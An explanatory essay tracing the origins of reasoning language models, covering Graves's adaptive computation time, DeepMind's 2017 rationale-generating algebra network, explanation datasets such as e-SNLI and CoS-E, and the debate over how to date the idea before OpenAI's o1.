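# When did language-model reasoning begin? Adaptive computation, written solutions, chain-of-thought and the lag to deployment

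## What counts as a reasoning model, and what would count as its origin

A reasoning model is a language model that works through a problem in a long series of intermediate steps before it gives an answer. OpenAI released the first publicly available one, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024, and models of this type have since driven much of AI's progress in mathematics, programming and science. Researchers have traced the idea to work from 2016, 2017, late 2021 and January 2022, so the gap between idea and product ranges from about 2.6 to 8.5 years, depending on the starting point. Much of the disagreement is about what the idea was, so this section begins with how these models work.

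### One pass per token

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It turns each input token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most leading models, each layer uses a mechanism called attention to draw in information from earlier tokens, then transforms the result. The top layer produces a final list of numbers, the hidden state, which the model converts into a single token from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens (Quanta Magazine, 2025). One run through all the layers is called a forward pass.

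To write a second token, the model adds the first to the text and runs again. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, write the procedure as

f⁰(x) = x,  fᵏ⁺¹(x) = fᵏ(x) · f(fᵏ(x)),

where x is the input, f is the function that picks the next token, and the dot means "append".

The stack has the same number of layers on every run, which caps the number of sequential computing steps in a pass (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers*, 2026). The amount of arithmetic is also nearly constant. In her review *Why We Think* (2025), the AI researcher Lilian Weng puts it at roughly two operations per token for each parameter, or adjustable number set by training. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, therefore performs about 350 billion operations per token, whether the next token is "the" or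 the crucial digit of a long calculation.

Suppose someone asks such a model to multiply 12345 by 56789 and answer immediately. The product is 701,060,205, and the model must produce the leading digits in its first pass, before it has written anything down, with the same number of layers it would use for 2 times 3. A longer question gets more computation, since every input token passes through the stack, but length is a poor guide to difficulty. Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, gives the example of Fermat's conjecture, which fitted in a margin but took three and a half centuries to prove. Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, thought that large language models had trouble with multi-step calculation at least partly because a transformer that answers in one pass cannot adjust its computation to the difficulty of the problem.

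Intermediate steps get around the limit because each token the model writes is fed back into its first layer, so the next pass can use a result that took a whole pass to compute. A model with 100 layers that writes 1,000 tokens before its answer can therefore chain together roughly 100,000 layers of computation.

Theorists have worked out how much intermediate steps could expand the range of problems a transformer can solve. A transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, roughly those that a circuit can solve without getting deeper as the input gets longer. Unless some widely held conjectures are false, such a transformer cannot track an arbitrary finite-state machine (a device that reads symbols one at a time and updates its state after each) or check whether a route connects two points in a network. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that the gain from intermediate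 steps depends on how many there are. If their number grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the gain is slight. If it grows in proportion to the length, the transformer can track any finite-state machine, and with a polynomial number of steps it can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that T steps are enough for any problem that a Boolean circuit with T gates can solve. These results concern what a somewhat idealised transformer could compute with some setting of its parameters, which training may never find.

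### Prompted and trained reasoning

Some definitions of "reasoning model" are broader than others. Stanford HAI's *What is a Reasoning Model?* describes an AI system designed to solve complex problems by generating a step-by-step sequence of thought. That could arguably include an ordinary 2022 model asked to show its working. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "reasoning systems" more narrowly, for systems that process information for longer and that developers have trained to produce explicit reasoning steps. Only the narrower definition distinguishes o1 from earlier models.

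The same report gives two answers to a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning immediately answers "sugar cube" and then justifies it line by line. A reasoning model considers a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compares them with the clues, and settles on the coffee bean. Both models write out an explanation, but the first model's comes after its answer and so cannot change it.

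A user can get such steps from a model without retraining it. Wei, Wang and colleagues did this in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) by putting a few worked examples into the prompt, the text that the model receives. They called the steps a chain of thought, meaning a series of intermediate steps in natural language that lead to the final output. This is prompted reasoning, and it depends on what the user types.

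In trained reasoning, the developer changes the model's parameters so that it writes steps without being asked and, ideally, writes better ones. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts, some attempts earn a reward, and the training algorithm makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) describes the version used to train many recent reasoning models, in which automatic checks determine the rewards in domains such as mathematics and code.

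OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced o1, reported that accuracy rose both with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent on each answer. On the 2024 AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad, the earlier GPT-4o solved 9.3% of the problems in a single attempt, o1-preview solved 44.6%, and the full o1, which OpenAI had not yet released, solved 74.4%. Users saw a model-generated summary instead of the raw chain of thought.

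The label has since become less precise. According to Real Python's *reasoning model*, the major vendors now offer reasoning as an effort setting on their general-purpose models, so the same product may reason at length or hardly at all. It therefore makes more sense to date the training than the product category.

### Three components, five candidates

Trained reasoning has three components, and they can come apart.

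*Variable computation* means that the system uses more computing steps on some inputs than on others. These steps do not have to produce text. Quanta Magazine describes an experimental model, Coconut, that feeds its hidden state directly back into its stack of layers without converting it into a token.

*Written intermediate steps* are the worked solution, in words or symbols, placed before the answer. They also involve some variable computation, because a longer solution takes more passes through the model, so the two components overlap.

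*Training that rewards correct answers* means that the model produces its own steps, something checks the final answer, and a correct answer makes the model more likely to produce similar steps. Training a model to reproduce human-written solutions does not count. OpenAI's announcement gives no details of the reward used to train o1, but Weng's review places o1 among the models that learned from problems with automatically checkable solutions.

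Five works have a serious claim to be the origin. Graves let recurrent networks, an older design that applies the same layer repeatedly, learn how many steps to take on each input. *Program Induction by Rationale Generation* (Ling, Yogatama and colleagues, 2017) trained a small special-purpose model to write out solutions to algebra problems before choosing an answer. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) had GPT-3 models write many candidate solutions and trained a second model, the verifier, to pick the best. Nye and colleagues trained large language models to write intermediate results into a "scratchpad". Wei and colleagues got models to write out intermediate steps by prompting alone.

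| Work | Year | Variable computation | Written steps | Training that rewards correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graves | 2016 | Yes, learned | No | Not in this sense: ordinary training towards the right output |
| Ling and colleagues | 2017 | Through the length of the solution | Yes | No: human-written solutions |
| Cobbe and colleagues | 2021 | Through length, plus many candidates per problem | Yes | For the verifier, not for the model that writes |
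| Nye and colleagues | 2021 | Through the length of the scratchpad | Yes | No: worked steps supplied as text |
| Wei and colleagues | 2022 | Through the length of the chain | Yes | No training at all |

The entry for Graves in the last column is debatable. His network's training signal depended only on its output and a penalty for time, and no human specified its intermediate states. In that respect it is closer to o1 than the models that learned from written solutions are. But its training did not involve trying different attempts and keeping the ones that worked.

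No row has all three components in full. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) combines them by repeatedly retraining a language model on only those of its written solutions that reached the right answer. Anyone who thinks the idea is the combination could fairly date its origin to *STaR*, which is later than any of the usual candidates.

### Four ways to date an idea

The date of origin matters to forecasters because the time past ideas took to become products is one of the few guides to how long current ideas will take. For example, *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) uses a measured lead time of about two years to project which research topics will surge in 2026–2028. Any such lead time depends on where the measurement starts.

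People who date ideas tend to use one of four rules, often without naming it.

- First statement: the earliest publication that describes the idea, whether or not anyone had made it work. Descriptions are cheap, and a determined reader can nearly always find an older one.
- First working demonstration: the earliest experiment in which a system with the idea did better than the same system without it. The system can be tiny and the task artificial.
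- First result on general-purpose models: the earliest success with models that handle many kinds of task. This date cannot fall before such models existed, so it partly records when they arrived.
- Nearest ancestor with documented descent: the most recent earlier work that the makers of the product demonstrably built on, judging by citations, shared authors or borrowed terms. It favours late dates, and it relies on what companies choose to disclose.

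These rules can give different answers even for a single component, such as the bare idea that a network should run for longer on some inputs than on others. Graves cites an earlier design, Self-Delimiting Neural Networks, in which a "halting neuron" ended an update once its activity crossed a threshold. If an idea originates when it is first stated, this one is older than 2016.

If the origin is the first working demonstration, the date is probably March 2016, when Graves published his method. This assumes that "working" requires the network to learn from its own errors when to stop, which the halting neuron did not do. Within months, *Learning to Reason with Adaptive Computation* (Neumann, Stenetorp and Riedel, 2016) described Graves's method as the first example of a network with a static computational graph (roughly, fixed wiring) whose number of steps could depend on the input.

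For general-purpose models, the date moves to late 2021, when Nye and colleagues listed "adaptive computation time" as the first advantage of their scratchpad. If one works backwards from o1, the nearest ancestor looks like Wei and colleagues' paper of January 2022, because OpenAI calls the steps it trained a "chain of thought", the term that paper coined.

That last conclusion is open to challenge, because documented descent could point to late 2021 as well. Cobbe and colleagues worked at OpenAI, and one result in the o1 announcement, 93% on the AIME, came from ranking 1,000 sampled solutions with a learned scoring function, which is very close to what their verifier did.

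In the opening lines of her review, on the front page of her blog (*Welcome to Lil’Log*), Weng handles the question in passing by sorting the five candidates into two groups. She puts Graves, Ling and Cobbe under test-time compute, which is computation used when a trained model answers rather than during training, and Nye and Wei under chain of thought. Read as a genealogy, this grouping gives one line of work on computation that starts in 2016 and another on text that starts in 2021.

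Later in the review, Weng gives a different short history, this time of intermediate steps. It starts with Ling and colleagues, whose work Cobbe and colleagues expanded, then moves to the scratchpad and the chain of thought, without mentioning Graves. Neither version is wrong, since a written solution is also extra computation and Ling and Cobbe fit under either heading. But Weng was crediting useful work, which need not mean tracing who learned from whom.

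The papers' own introductions suggest different connections, each linking a paper in one of the two groups on Weng's front page to work in the other. Wei and colleagues name Ling and Cobbe as the earlier work that had trained models to write steps in natural language. Nye and colleagues cite Graves but present the scratchpad as "a different approach", so the citation is better evidence that they knew his work than that they built on it.

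## 2016: recurrent networks that learn how long to compute

Graves's method, adaptive computation time (ACT), is the oldest of the five candidates and the only one without written reasoning. The case for it as the origin of reasoning models therefore rests on variable computation alone. Graves did get networks to vary how much they compute, but it is less clear that this is what improved them.

### How ACT works

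A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a state, a fixed-size list of numbers that serves as its memory. For each item it computes a new state from the old one, and then an output from the new state:

sₜ = S(sₜ₋₁, xₜ),  yₜ = W sₜ + b,

where xₜ is the item, sₜ the state, yₜ the output, S the update rule, and W and b are numbers set by training. An ordinary recurrent network applies S once per item, however hard the item is. A researcher can buy it more time by padding the sequence with blanks, a trick that later came back in language models as "pause tokens", but then the researcher decides how much time to buy.

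ACT lets the network apply S several times to the same item before moving to the next. Graves used the same weights for every repeat, so extra steps add computation but not parameters. He also added a flag to the input to mark whether an item was new or repeated.

After each update, an extra "halting unit" computes a halting value between 0 and 1 from the state, using a sigmoid (an S-shaped function that maps any number into that range). The network stops at the first step where the sum of its halting values is at least 1 − ε. Graves set ε to 0.01. Without ε, every item would take at least two steps, because a sigmoid never reaches 1.

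Each step then gets a weight. For every step but the last, the weight is the halting value. The last step gets whatever weight makes the weights add up to 1. The final state and output for the item are weighted averages over all the steps.

Suppose the halting values for one item are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6:

| Step | Halting value | Running total | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
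| 3 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 0.3 |

The total passes 0.99 at the third step, so the network takes three steps. The first two add up to 0.7, which leaves a remainder of 0.3 as the weight for the third. If the outputs at the three steps were 1, 2 and 4, the final output would be 0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.4.

Graves used an average instead of having the network toss a weighted coin after each step to decide whether to stop. Coin tosses make training noisy, and the noise accumulates over a long series of decisions. With an average, ordinary gradient descent, which nudges each parameter in the direction that reduces the error, can adjust the halting values too.

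Nothing so far discourages the network from taking as many steps as it can. Graves therefore charged for time. The ponder cost of an item is the number of steps plus the remainder, or 3 + 0.3 = 3.3 in the example. Training minimises

L + τP,

where L is the ordinary error, P is the ponder cost summed over the sequence, and τ is a penalty that the researcher chooses. Raising an early halting value shrinks the remainder, so the penalty pushes all the halting values before the last one upwards, towards stopping sooner. The error can push either way. If the last step gave a better output than an earlier one, training lowers the earlier halting value, which shifts weight to the last step.

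This scheme has a flaw, which is that a small change in a halting value can make the ponder cost jump. If the third halting value in the example were 0.28, the total would be 0.98, so the network would need a fourth step and the cost would be at least 4.02. At 0.30, the cost would drop back to 3.3. Gradient descent cannot handle such jumps, so Graves treated the number of steps as fixed during training and reduced only the remainder.

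He did not penalize the expected number of steps, which would have been more natural if the halting values were probabilities of stopping, because networks trained that way learned to avoid the penalty without computing less. They put nearly all the weight on the first step, which kept the expected number of steps low, then continued computing and made the numbers at the last step so large that they still dominated the average.

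### What the experiments found

Graves tested ACT on four artificial tasks and one real one, training 20 networks at each setting of τ. The parity task best illustrates the purpose of ACT. The input was a single list of 64 numbers. A random number of them, from 1 to 64, were 1 or −1, and the rest were 0. The network had to decide whether the count of 1s was odd.

This is trivial for a recurrent network that receives the numbers one at a time, since it needs only a switch that flips at each 1. It is hard when all 64 arrive together, because the number of patterns a shallow network must distinguish grows exponentially with the number of bits. Without ACT, the network made one update and had a mean error of almost 40%, compared with 50% for guessing. With ACT and a penalty of 0.03 or less, the mean error was below 5%. In the more successful networks, the number of steps also grew roughly in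 proportion to the number of bits that counted, as one would hope if computation tracks difficulty.

ACT did not always spend fewer steps on easier problems. In the logic task, each item required the network to apply up to ten logic gates in turn. ACT cut the error from about 20% to almost zero, but some networks took more than ten steps on items with a single gate, the easiest case. ACT did better on addition, where networks solved the task at every time penalty tried and those that used the fewest steps took about one per digit.

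Graves says that he designed these three tasks to favour ACT, by putting sequential problems into single inputs that take several steps to process. In the fourth task, sorting up to 15 numbers, he presented the numbers one by one. ACT still reduced the error, but only from around 12% to around 6%, and the best networks did roughly nine times as much computation.

On the real task, predicting the next character in Wikipedia text, error rates were similar with and without ACT, and the networks took few extra steps. They took those steps at the spaces between words, and took more at commas and full stops. They took no extra steps on random ID numbers, which are hard to predict but don't become easier with more computation. This is the most relevant of the five results to the history of language models, and also the weakest. In 2016 there was little sign that more computation would much help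 a network trained to predict text.

Graves also acknowledged that the networks' behaviour was "quite sensitive" to the penalty τ and that he had no principled way to choose it. If the penalty is too high, the network takes only one step and ACT has no effect. So the researcher still sets the overall amount of computation, and the network learns only how to distribute it.

### More steps, or the right number of steps?

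Graves compared networks that could take many steps with networks that took one. His results therefore show that extra steps help on some tasks, but not that adapting the number of steps to each case helps.

The first follow-up to describe the extra steps as reasoning came in October 2016, when Neumann and colleagues applied ACT to textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Its fixed-step comparisons were not very good. In one example, the first sentence describes an elderly gentleman near a bus stop using an umbrella for shelter in a thunderstorm, and the second describes an old man with a closed umbrella sheltering under the bus stop. A person might check off the man, the umbrella and the bad weather before noticing that a closed umbrella gives no shelter. The model's steps were harder to interpret than these. At each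 step, it shifted its attention over the words of both sentences and updated its state, and the halting unit determined when to stop.

On a standard collection of such sentence pairs, the adaptive model got 82.7% right, using five steps on average. Versions that always stopped after two, four or eight steps got 76.2%, 81.7% and 81.0%. The adaptive model therefore led the best fixed version by one percentage point, but that version used settings chosen to suit the adaptive model. Neumann and colleagues attributed a similar uptick in their validation results to the way ACT averages over steps, which is different from stopping at the right time. A simpler model with no adaptive steps and fewer than half the parameters did better than all of them, with 83.8%.

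*Comparing Fixed and Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Fojo, Campos and Giró-i-Nieto, 2018) compared ACT with a network that processes each input item a fixed number of times and has no halting unit. On Graves's parity and addition tasks, the fixed network did as well as ACT or better. A network that always took two steps learned parity in 22,000 training steps, while the fastest ACT network needed 53,000. On addition, a network with five fixed steps needed 514,000 training steps, against 899,000 for the best ACT setting, and ACT failed to learn the task at two of the four penalties tried.

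Fojo and colleagues also say that the fixed network needed fewer repetitions. This is true for addition, which the fixed network could solve with three repetitions, while the most economical successful ACT network averaged about five. On parity, however, one ACT network averaged 1.81, slightly fewer than the fixed network's two. A network that finds the parity of up to 64 bits in about two steps is not counting them one by one, so only some solutions take an extra step for each increase in difficulty.

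The test covers only two artificial tasks, and researchers must still tune the number of repeats for each. Two repeats were enough for parity but not for addition. ACT, however, requires them to tune τ, which Fojo and colleagues reasonably call the less intuitive of the two settings. On this evidence, most of what ACT achieved in 2016 came from giving the network more computation steps, and little or none from letting it adjust their number.

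Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues (2018) provided better evidence for adaptation in *Universal Transformers*, using a different kind of network. They replaced the transformer's stack of distinct layers with a single layer applied repeatedly, revising the representation of every word in parallel. They then added ACT separately at each position, so the model could finish with one word early and keep working on another.

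They tested it on bAbI, a set of 20 kinds of simple question about short stories. Some questions depend on one fact in the story and others on two or three. The model averaged 2.3 steps per position for one fact, 3.1 for two and 3.8 for three. With 1,000 training examples per task and all the tasks learned together, adaptive halting reduced the average error from 8.5% to 7.8% and the number of failed tasks from eight to five. It made a much larger difference on LAMBADA, where a model has to supply a missing word that people can guess only from the wider passage. Perplexity, which is lower when a model gives the right word a higher probability, fell on the development set from 279 with a fixed six steps to 134 with adaptive halting. In machine translation, adaptive halting made the results slightly worse.

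In March 2016, a network first learned by gradient descent how many steps to take. Dehghani and colleagues say they were the first to show that such a mechanism can improve accuracy. If they are right, the first working demonstration came later. The first solid evidence that this beat taking a fixed number of steps came in July 2018, or in October 2016 if Neumann's gain of one percentage point counts.

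### What became of ACT

Some later work tried to repair the halting rule. In *Probabilistic Adaptive Computation Time*, Figurnov, Sobolev and Vetrov (2017) treated the number of steps as a random variable, with a built-in preference for small numbers, and described ACT as an "ad-hoc relaxation" of their model. Their method matched ACT's balance of speed and accuracy in image recognition while using less memory. Banino and colleagues also made halting probabilistic in PonderNet (2021). Their reason, quoted in *Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026), was that ACT is "notably unstable" and sensitive to the setting that trades accuracy against computation. Graves had reported this weakness in 2016. By 2021, many people who built on the Universal Transformer were leaving ACT out, according to the 2026 paper.

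A recent test suggests that better tuning would not be enough to fix ACT. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) trained a Universal Transformer with ACT to say whether one point in a network can be reached from another, then tested it on problems that needed longer routes than it had seen in training. The model took barely any more steps, and from eight hops onwards it did no better than chance. It had learned how long to compute on familiar problems, but not how to recognise when a new one was harder. The researchers abandoned learned halting and set the number of steps by hand. The recent revival of recurrent depth in larger language models also owes more to repeated layers than to ACT's halting unit.

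The purpose of the work had also shifted. Graves wanted both to make hard problems learnable and to use less computation on easy inputs. Figurnov and colleagues focused on the second aim because deep networks need so much computation. Later work on reasoning models focused on hard problems instead, using far more computation on each answer to get more answers right.

### Earlier claims

The starting date can also be set earlier, at the self-delimiting networks that Graves cites. Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose student Graves had been, devised them. His paper *Self-Delimiting Neural Networks* (2012) takes the principle from theoretical computer science, where a self-delimiting program determines its own length as it runs. Each use of a connection also adds a penalty, and the search for good weights favours short, fast programs, so the 2012 design already had something like a penalty for computation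 time.

That report left its experiments to later papers. *First Experiments with PowerPlay* (2012), which Schmidhuber co-wrote, ran a network with a halt neuron that invented its own motor-control tasks and learned to solve them. In that design, the halt neuron either crosses its threshold or does not, so training gets no information about whether stopping slightly earlier would have been better. Graves gave the halting decision a gradient, which supplies this information and is why ACT could be added to any recurrent network. This was a real advance in training networks that decide when to stop, but such networks already existed.

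Schmidhuber himself puts more weight on a different work, his 2015 "reinforcement learning (RL) prompt engineer". In the latest version of *Deep Learning* (Schmidhuber, 2019), a long history of his own laboratory, he writes that DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, "used elements of" this work and a 2018 refinement of it. He calls the result "a distilled chain of thought system".

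*On Learning to Think* (Schmidhuber, 2015) is a technical report dated 30 November, four months before ACT. It proposes a pair of recurrent networks. A large world model learns to predict everything the system observes, and a small controller learns from reward to choose actions. The world model's weights stay frozen while the controller learns, but the controller can send signals into it and read signals out, both before and while it acts. Schmidhuber describes this as giving the controller time to "think".

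He justifies the design by arguing that the world model should already contain much of what the controller needs. In his example, the model has been trained on videos of people placing toys in boxes, and the controller has to make a robot do the same. Human and robot arms move differently, but a controller that learns to query the model should have far less left to learn than one that starts from nothing.

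This claim has more merit than his phrasing may suggest. To make reasoning models, developers broadly do what it describes. They first train a large predictive network, then use reward to train a system to draw on what the network has learned over a series of internal steps. ACT has no counterpart to the reward. If the origin is the first description of this method, *On Learning to Think* has a better case than Graves's work.

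The claim about DeepSeek-R1 is harder to accept. The controller and the world model exchange activations, the numbers inside a network, rather than words, so there is no chain of thought in the usual sense. They are also two separate networks, whereas training a reasoning model changes the language model itself. The 2018 refinement, presumably *One Big Net For Everything* (Schmidhuber, 2018), does answer that second point, because it applies the earlier ideas to a single network that keeps learning new tasks without forgetting old ones. But the 2015 report contains no experiments, so it cannot count as a working demonstration. The word "used" also suggests that DeepSeek's engineers worked from his ideas, but the passage shows only a resemblance. Two groups can easily arrive at the same broad outline, especially one this general.

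### How good is the case for 2016?

The best argument for 2016 is that Graves clearly stated the aim that a network should learn how much computation each problem needs. People still describe reasoning models in much the same terms, and the scratchpad paper reused his phrase "adaptive computation time".

Some of the people who went on to build reasoning models knew of ACT, though this doesn't show that they built on it. Graves thanks Dario Amodei, now the chief executive of Anthropic, and others for noticing the jumps in the ponder cost. Łukasz Kaiser, who co-wrote the Universal Transformer paper, later co-wrote the 2021 verifier paper at OpenAI. The link from Schmidhuber's halt neuron to ACT is better documented than any link from ACT to o1, because Graves was Schmidhuber's student and cites his work.

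One argument against dating language-model reasoning to 2016 is that ACT networks don't write down their steps. Written steps make reasoning legible, and they also give a model more memory. An ACT network has to keep everything it has worked out about an item in a state of fixed size, however long it runs. A model that writes its steps down can look back at all of them, so its memory grows as it works. ACT runs were also short, at about five steps per example for Neumann and fewer than four per position on bAbI, whereas a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens.

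ACT's training also did not reward good reasoning. Gradient descent adjusted a single sequence of steps leading to the answer, and the only part of the training objective that directly concerned the number of steps penalized taking more of them.

The method of teaching a network when to stop computing, using gradient descent, dates from March 2016. It is narrower than the idea behind reasoning models, and o1 is not known to use it.

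## 2017: models trained to write out solutions to algebra problems

Graves's networks could compute for longer on a hard problem, but they left no record of their steps. In May 2017, fourteen months after ACT, the DeepMind paper *Program Induction by Rationale Generation* described a network that wrote out its solution to an algebra problem in words and formulas, called a rationale, before choosing an answer. The network got only about a third of its test questions right, so the case for 2017 as the start of language-model reasoning rests more on the idea than on the result.

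### A hundred thousand worked solutions

To train such a network, Ling and colleagues needed many problems with worked solutions. They started with 34,202 multiple-choice questions from sources such as practice material for the GMAT and GRE, two graduate admissions tests. They then had crowdworkers write 70,318 more. Each worker saw five of the original questions, picked one and wrote a similar question with a different answer and worked solution. Some workers wrote a new problem on the same topic, while others changed little more than the numbers.

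Each question in the dataset, AQuA, has five options, so guessing gets 20% right. The average rationale is 106 tokens long. The researchers set aside 250 questions for development and 250 for the final test, and removed training questions that closely resembled them, which left 100,949 for training.

One question asks for the ratio of the speeds of two trains that travel in opposite directions, pass a man on a platform in 27 and 17 seconds, and pass each other in 23 seconds. If the speeds are x and y metres per second, the trains are 27x and 17y metres long, so (27x + 17y)/(x + y) = 23. Earlier systems could pass that equation to a solver and get x/y = 3/2. Ling and colleagues wanted their network to also write the intermediate steps, 27x + 17y = 23x + 23y and then 4x = 6y.

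### A program behind the text

The network was a two-layer LSTM, a kind of recurrent network that is good at retaining information over long sequences. Each layer had a state of 200 numbers. The network produced a program, and running the program produced the rationale.

Each instruction in the program has an operation, its inputs and a destination for the result, which is either the visible solution or a hidden memory for later use. The inputs can come from the question, the text so far, the memory or a fixed vocabulary. The simplest of the 22 operations writes a word. Twelve do mathematics, such as adding, taking square roots or counting combinations. Eight convert between formats, such as from text to numbers, and the last finds a value among the answer options and returns its letter.

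Ling and colleagues illustrate this with a question about the probability that two cards drawn from a pack of 52 are both kings. The human rationale starts by counting the possible pairs of cards, 52C2 = 1326. The program for that line runs as follows:

| Instruction | Result | Destination |
|---|---|---|
| Write 14 words and symbols, one at a time | "Let s be the sample space. Then n(s) =" | Solution |
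| Read "52" from the question as a number | 52 | Memory |
| Convert it back to text | "52" | Solution |
| Write three more symbols | "C 2 =" | Solution |
| Read the "2" just written as a number | 2 | Memory |
| Count the ways to choose 2 from 52 | 1326 | Memory |
| Convert the result to text | "1326" | Solution |

Only one of these instructions performs a calculation, and the rest of the rationale follows the same pattern. There are 4C2 = 6 ways to choose two kings from four, so the probability is 6/1326 = 1/221, and the lookup operation finds 1/221 under option C. The number 4 does not appear in the question, so a network that solved this problem would have to learn from other solutions that a pack contains four kings.

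On a new question, the system kept up to 200 promising partial programs at a time. It ran each instruction as it went and dropped any program that caused an error, such as taking the logarithm of zero. This search is one reason to class the work as test-time compute, as Weng does.

### Why the rationale made learning possible

AQuA contains rationales but no programs, so the network had to find the programs itself. Let x be the question with its options, y the rationale followed by the correct letter, and z a program. Training aimed to increase

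p(y | x) = Σ p(z | x),

where the sum runs over every program z that outputs exactly y. The network therefore got credit for any program that reproduced the human text. There are far too many such programs to list, so the researchers used a sample of them.

Finding even one such program is difficult, because a random program has almost no chance of printing a hundred particular tokens in the right order. The researchers therefore searched one token at a time, keeping only the instructions that could produce the next token, either directly or through a single hidden intermediate value. To produce "1326", the search had to find only one operation on two numbers that were already available. If 1/221 had been the only target, the search would have had to find two counts of combinations and a division, and to come up with the 4 by itself.

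Ling and colleagues report that their method failed without the rationales because there were too many possible programs. They point to a similar problem in 2016 work on question answering, where the learner had to find a query that gave the right answer.

However, a program can reproduce the text of a solution through incorrect reasoning. In the card problem, 4 + 2 also equals 6, so a program that added the two numbers would print the same line as one that counted pairs of kings. The network could learn which operation to use only from problems where the two operations give different results.

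### What the network could solve

The network got 36.4% of the 250 test questions right, compared with about 20% for guessing. Ling and colleagues also tested three networks that wrote the rationale directly, without a program, and these scored between 20.2% and 20.8%.

The three models that failed had trained on the same rationales as the full model, and they too wrote a solution before giving an answer. The simplest often produced little more than "Answer should be D". The other two could copy words from the question, and one could also copy from its own output. These two models' solutions scored more than three-quarters as high as the full model's on a standard measure of overlap with human text, yet their answers were no better than guesses. Writing out steps didn't help a network that couldn't do the arithmetic. The full model did better because the researchers had built in arithmetic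 operations, and the rationales allowed it to learn when to use them.

Most of the problems the network solved needed only one or two operations. In one, Billy cuts each cake into 10 slices and ends up with 120 slices, and the network had to find the number of cakes. It wrote "120 / 10 = 12 cakes. Answer is C". Ling and colleagues acknowledged that longer rationales were still an unsolved problem, because each added step made the task harder.

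### Solutions before the answer and explanations after it

Other researchers had already trained networks to explain their decisions. One 2016 system chose a label for an image and then wrote an explanation to fit the label. Ling and colleagues called this post-hoc justification and said that in their own work the rationale "gives rise to the answer".

An explanation can affect an answer only if it is written first, and even then it may not. After the 2017 network wrote its rationale, it could look up its result among the options, but it could also pick a letter without using that result. Ling and colleagues claimed only that their rationales were "more faithful" than explanations written after the answer, which seems about right.

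Wei and colleagues later tested whether it matters if the steps come before or after the answer, using LaMDA, a Google language model with 137 billion parameters. On grade-school mathematics problems, LaMDA scored 6.5% when it answered immediately, 14.3% when it wrote its steps first, and 6.1% when it wrote them after the answer.

The explanation datasets that followed AQuA gave less clear results. *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) added explanations to a standard set of 570,000 sentence pairs used in textual entailment, the task that Neumann and colleagues had studied. Annotators saw the correct label before writing their explanations. In one pair labelled "contradiction", the first sentence describes an adult holding a stick and the second an adult walking away empty-handed. The explanation is that someone holding a stick is using their hands.

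Camburu and colleagues tested explanations written before and after the label. A network that chose the label first and then explained it was right 83.96% of the time, almost the same as a network that gave no explanations. When one network wrote an explanation and another chose the label from that explanation alone, accuracy fell to between 81.6% and 81.7%. But the researchers judged 50% to 64% of these explanations correct, depending on the design, compared with 35% of those written after the label. Part of that improvement may have come from the researchers tuning the label-first network for accurate labels and the others for good explanations.

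Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, called the two orders "reasoning" and "rationalization". Their dataset, CoS-E, contains explanations for multiple-choice questions about everyday life, again written by annotators who knew the answer. The researchers trained OpenAI's first GPT model to write a short explanation without seeing the answer. A second model, BERT, then used the explanation to answer the question. Accuracy rose from 63.8% to 72.6% on questions with three options, but fell from 56.7% to 55.7% on a harder version with five.

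They also rewrote 50 of the explanations to be misleading. BERT's accuracy dropped from 60% to 30%, so it clearly relied on them. A reader could not have told from the text that it did. The explanations that GPT wrote before and after seeing an answer were often identical, or differed only in word order. People who saw an explanation without its question guessed the answer 42% of the time in both cases.

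CoS-E is closer to modern reasoning models than AQuA in one respect, because a pretrained language model wrote the text that came before the answer. However, the explanations were at most 20 tokens long and usually stated one relevant fact instead of working through steps.

A complete solution to an algebra problem includes the calculation that leads to the answer, but someone justifying an answer they already know can leave out all the work of finding it. This difference probably helps explain why writing before answering had such mixed effects.

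### Programs without words, and the trouble with AQuA

*MathQA* (Amini, Gabriel and colleagues, 2019) expressed solution steps as formal programs instead of prose. Crowdworkers turned 37,200 AQuA problems into programs, using a set of 58 operations. One problem asks how much fencing a rectangular field of 10 square feet needs if one 20-foot side is left open. The program divides 10 by 20 to get the short side, doubles the result and adds 20, which gives 21 feet.

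A network trained on these programs answered 37.9% of AQuA's test questions correctly, compared with 36.4% for the 2017 network. That is a difference of about four questions out of 250, but the new network was simpler and was trained on far fewer problems. On the evidence available in 2019, natural language seemed unnecessary, because formal steps worked at least as well and a computer could run them to check the result.

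Amini and colleagues also found many problems in AQuA. Some crowdworkers had changed the numbers in a question without updating the rationale, so the solution was wrong. Other rationales contained few or none of the necessary steps. When they tried to build programs automatically from the numbers in the rationales, only 61% of the programs passed a human check.

Out of 97,467 training problems, they counted 17,294 duplicates and classed 65,991 as solvable. The second figure understates AQuA's quality because "solvable" meant solvable by their kind of program. It excluded questions with non-numerical answers and those that require testing each option, although a person could test the options fairly easily.

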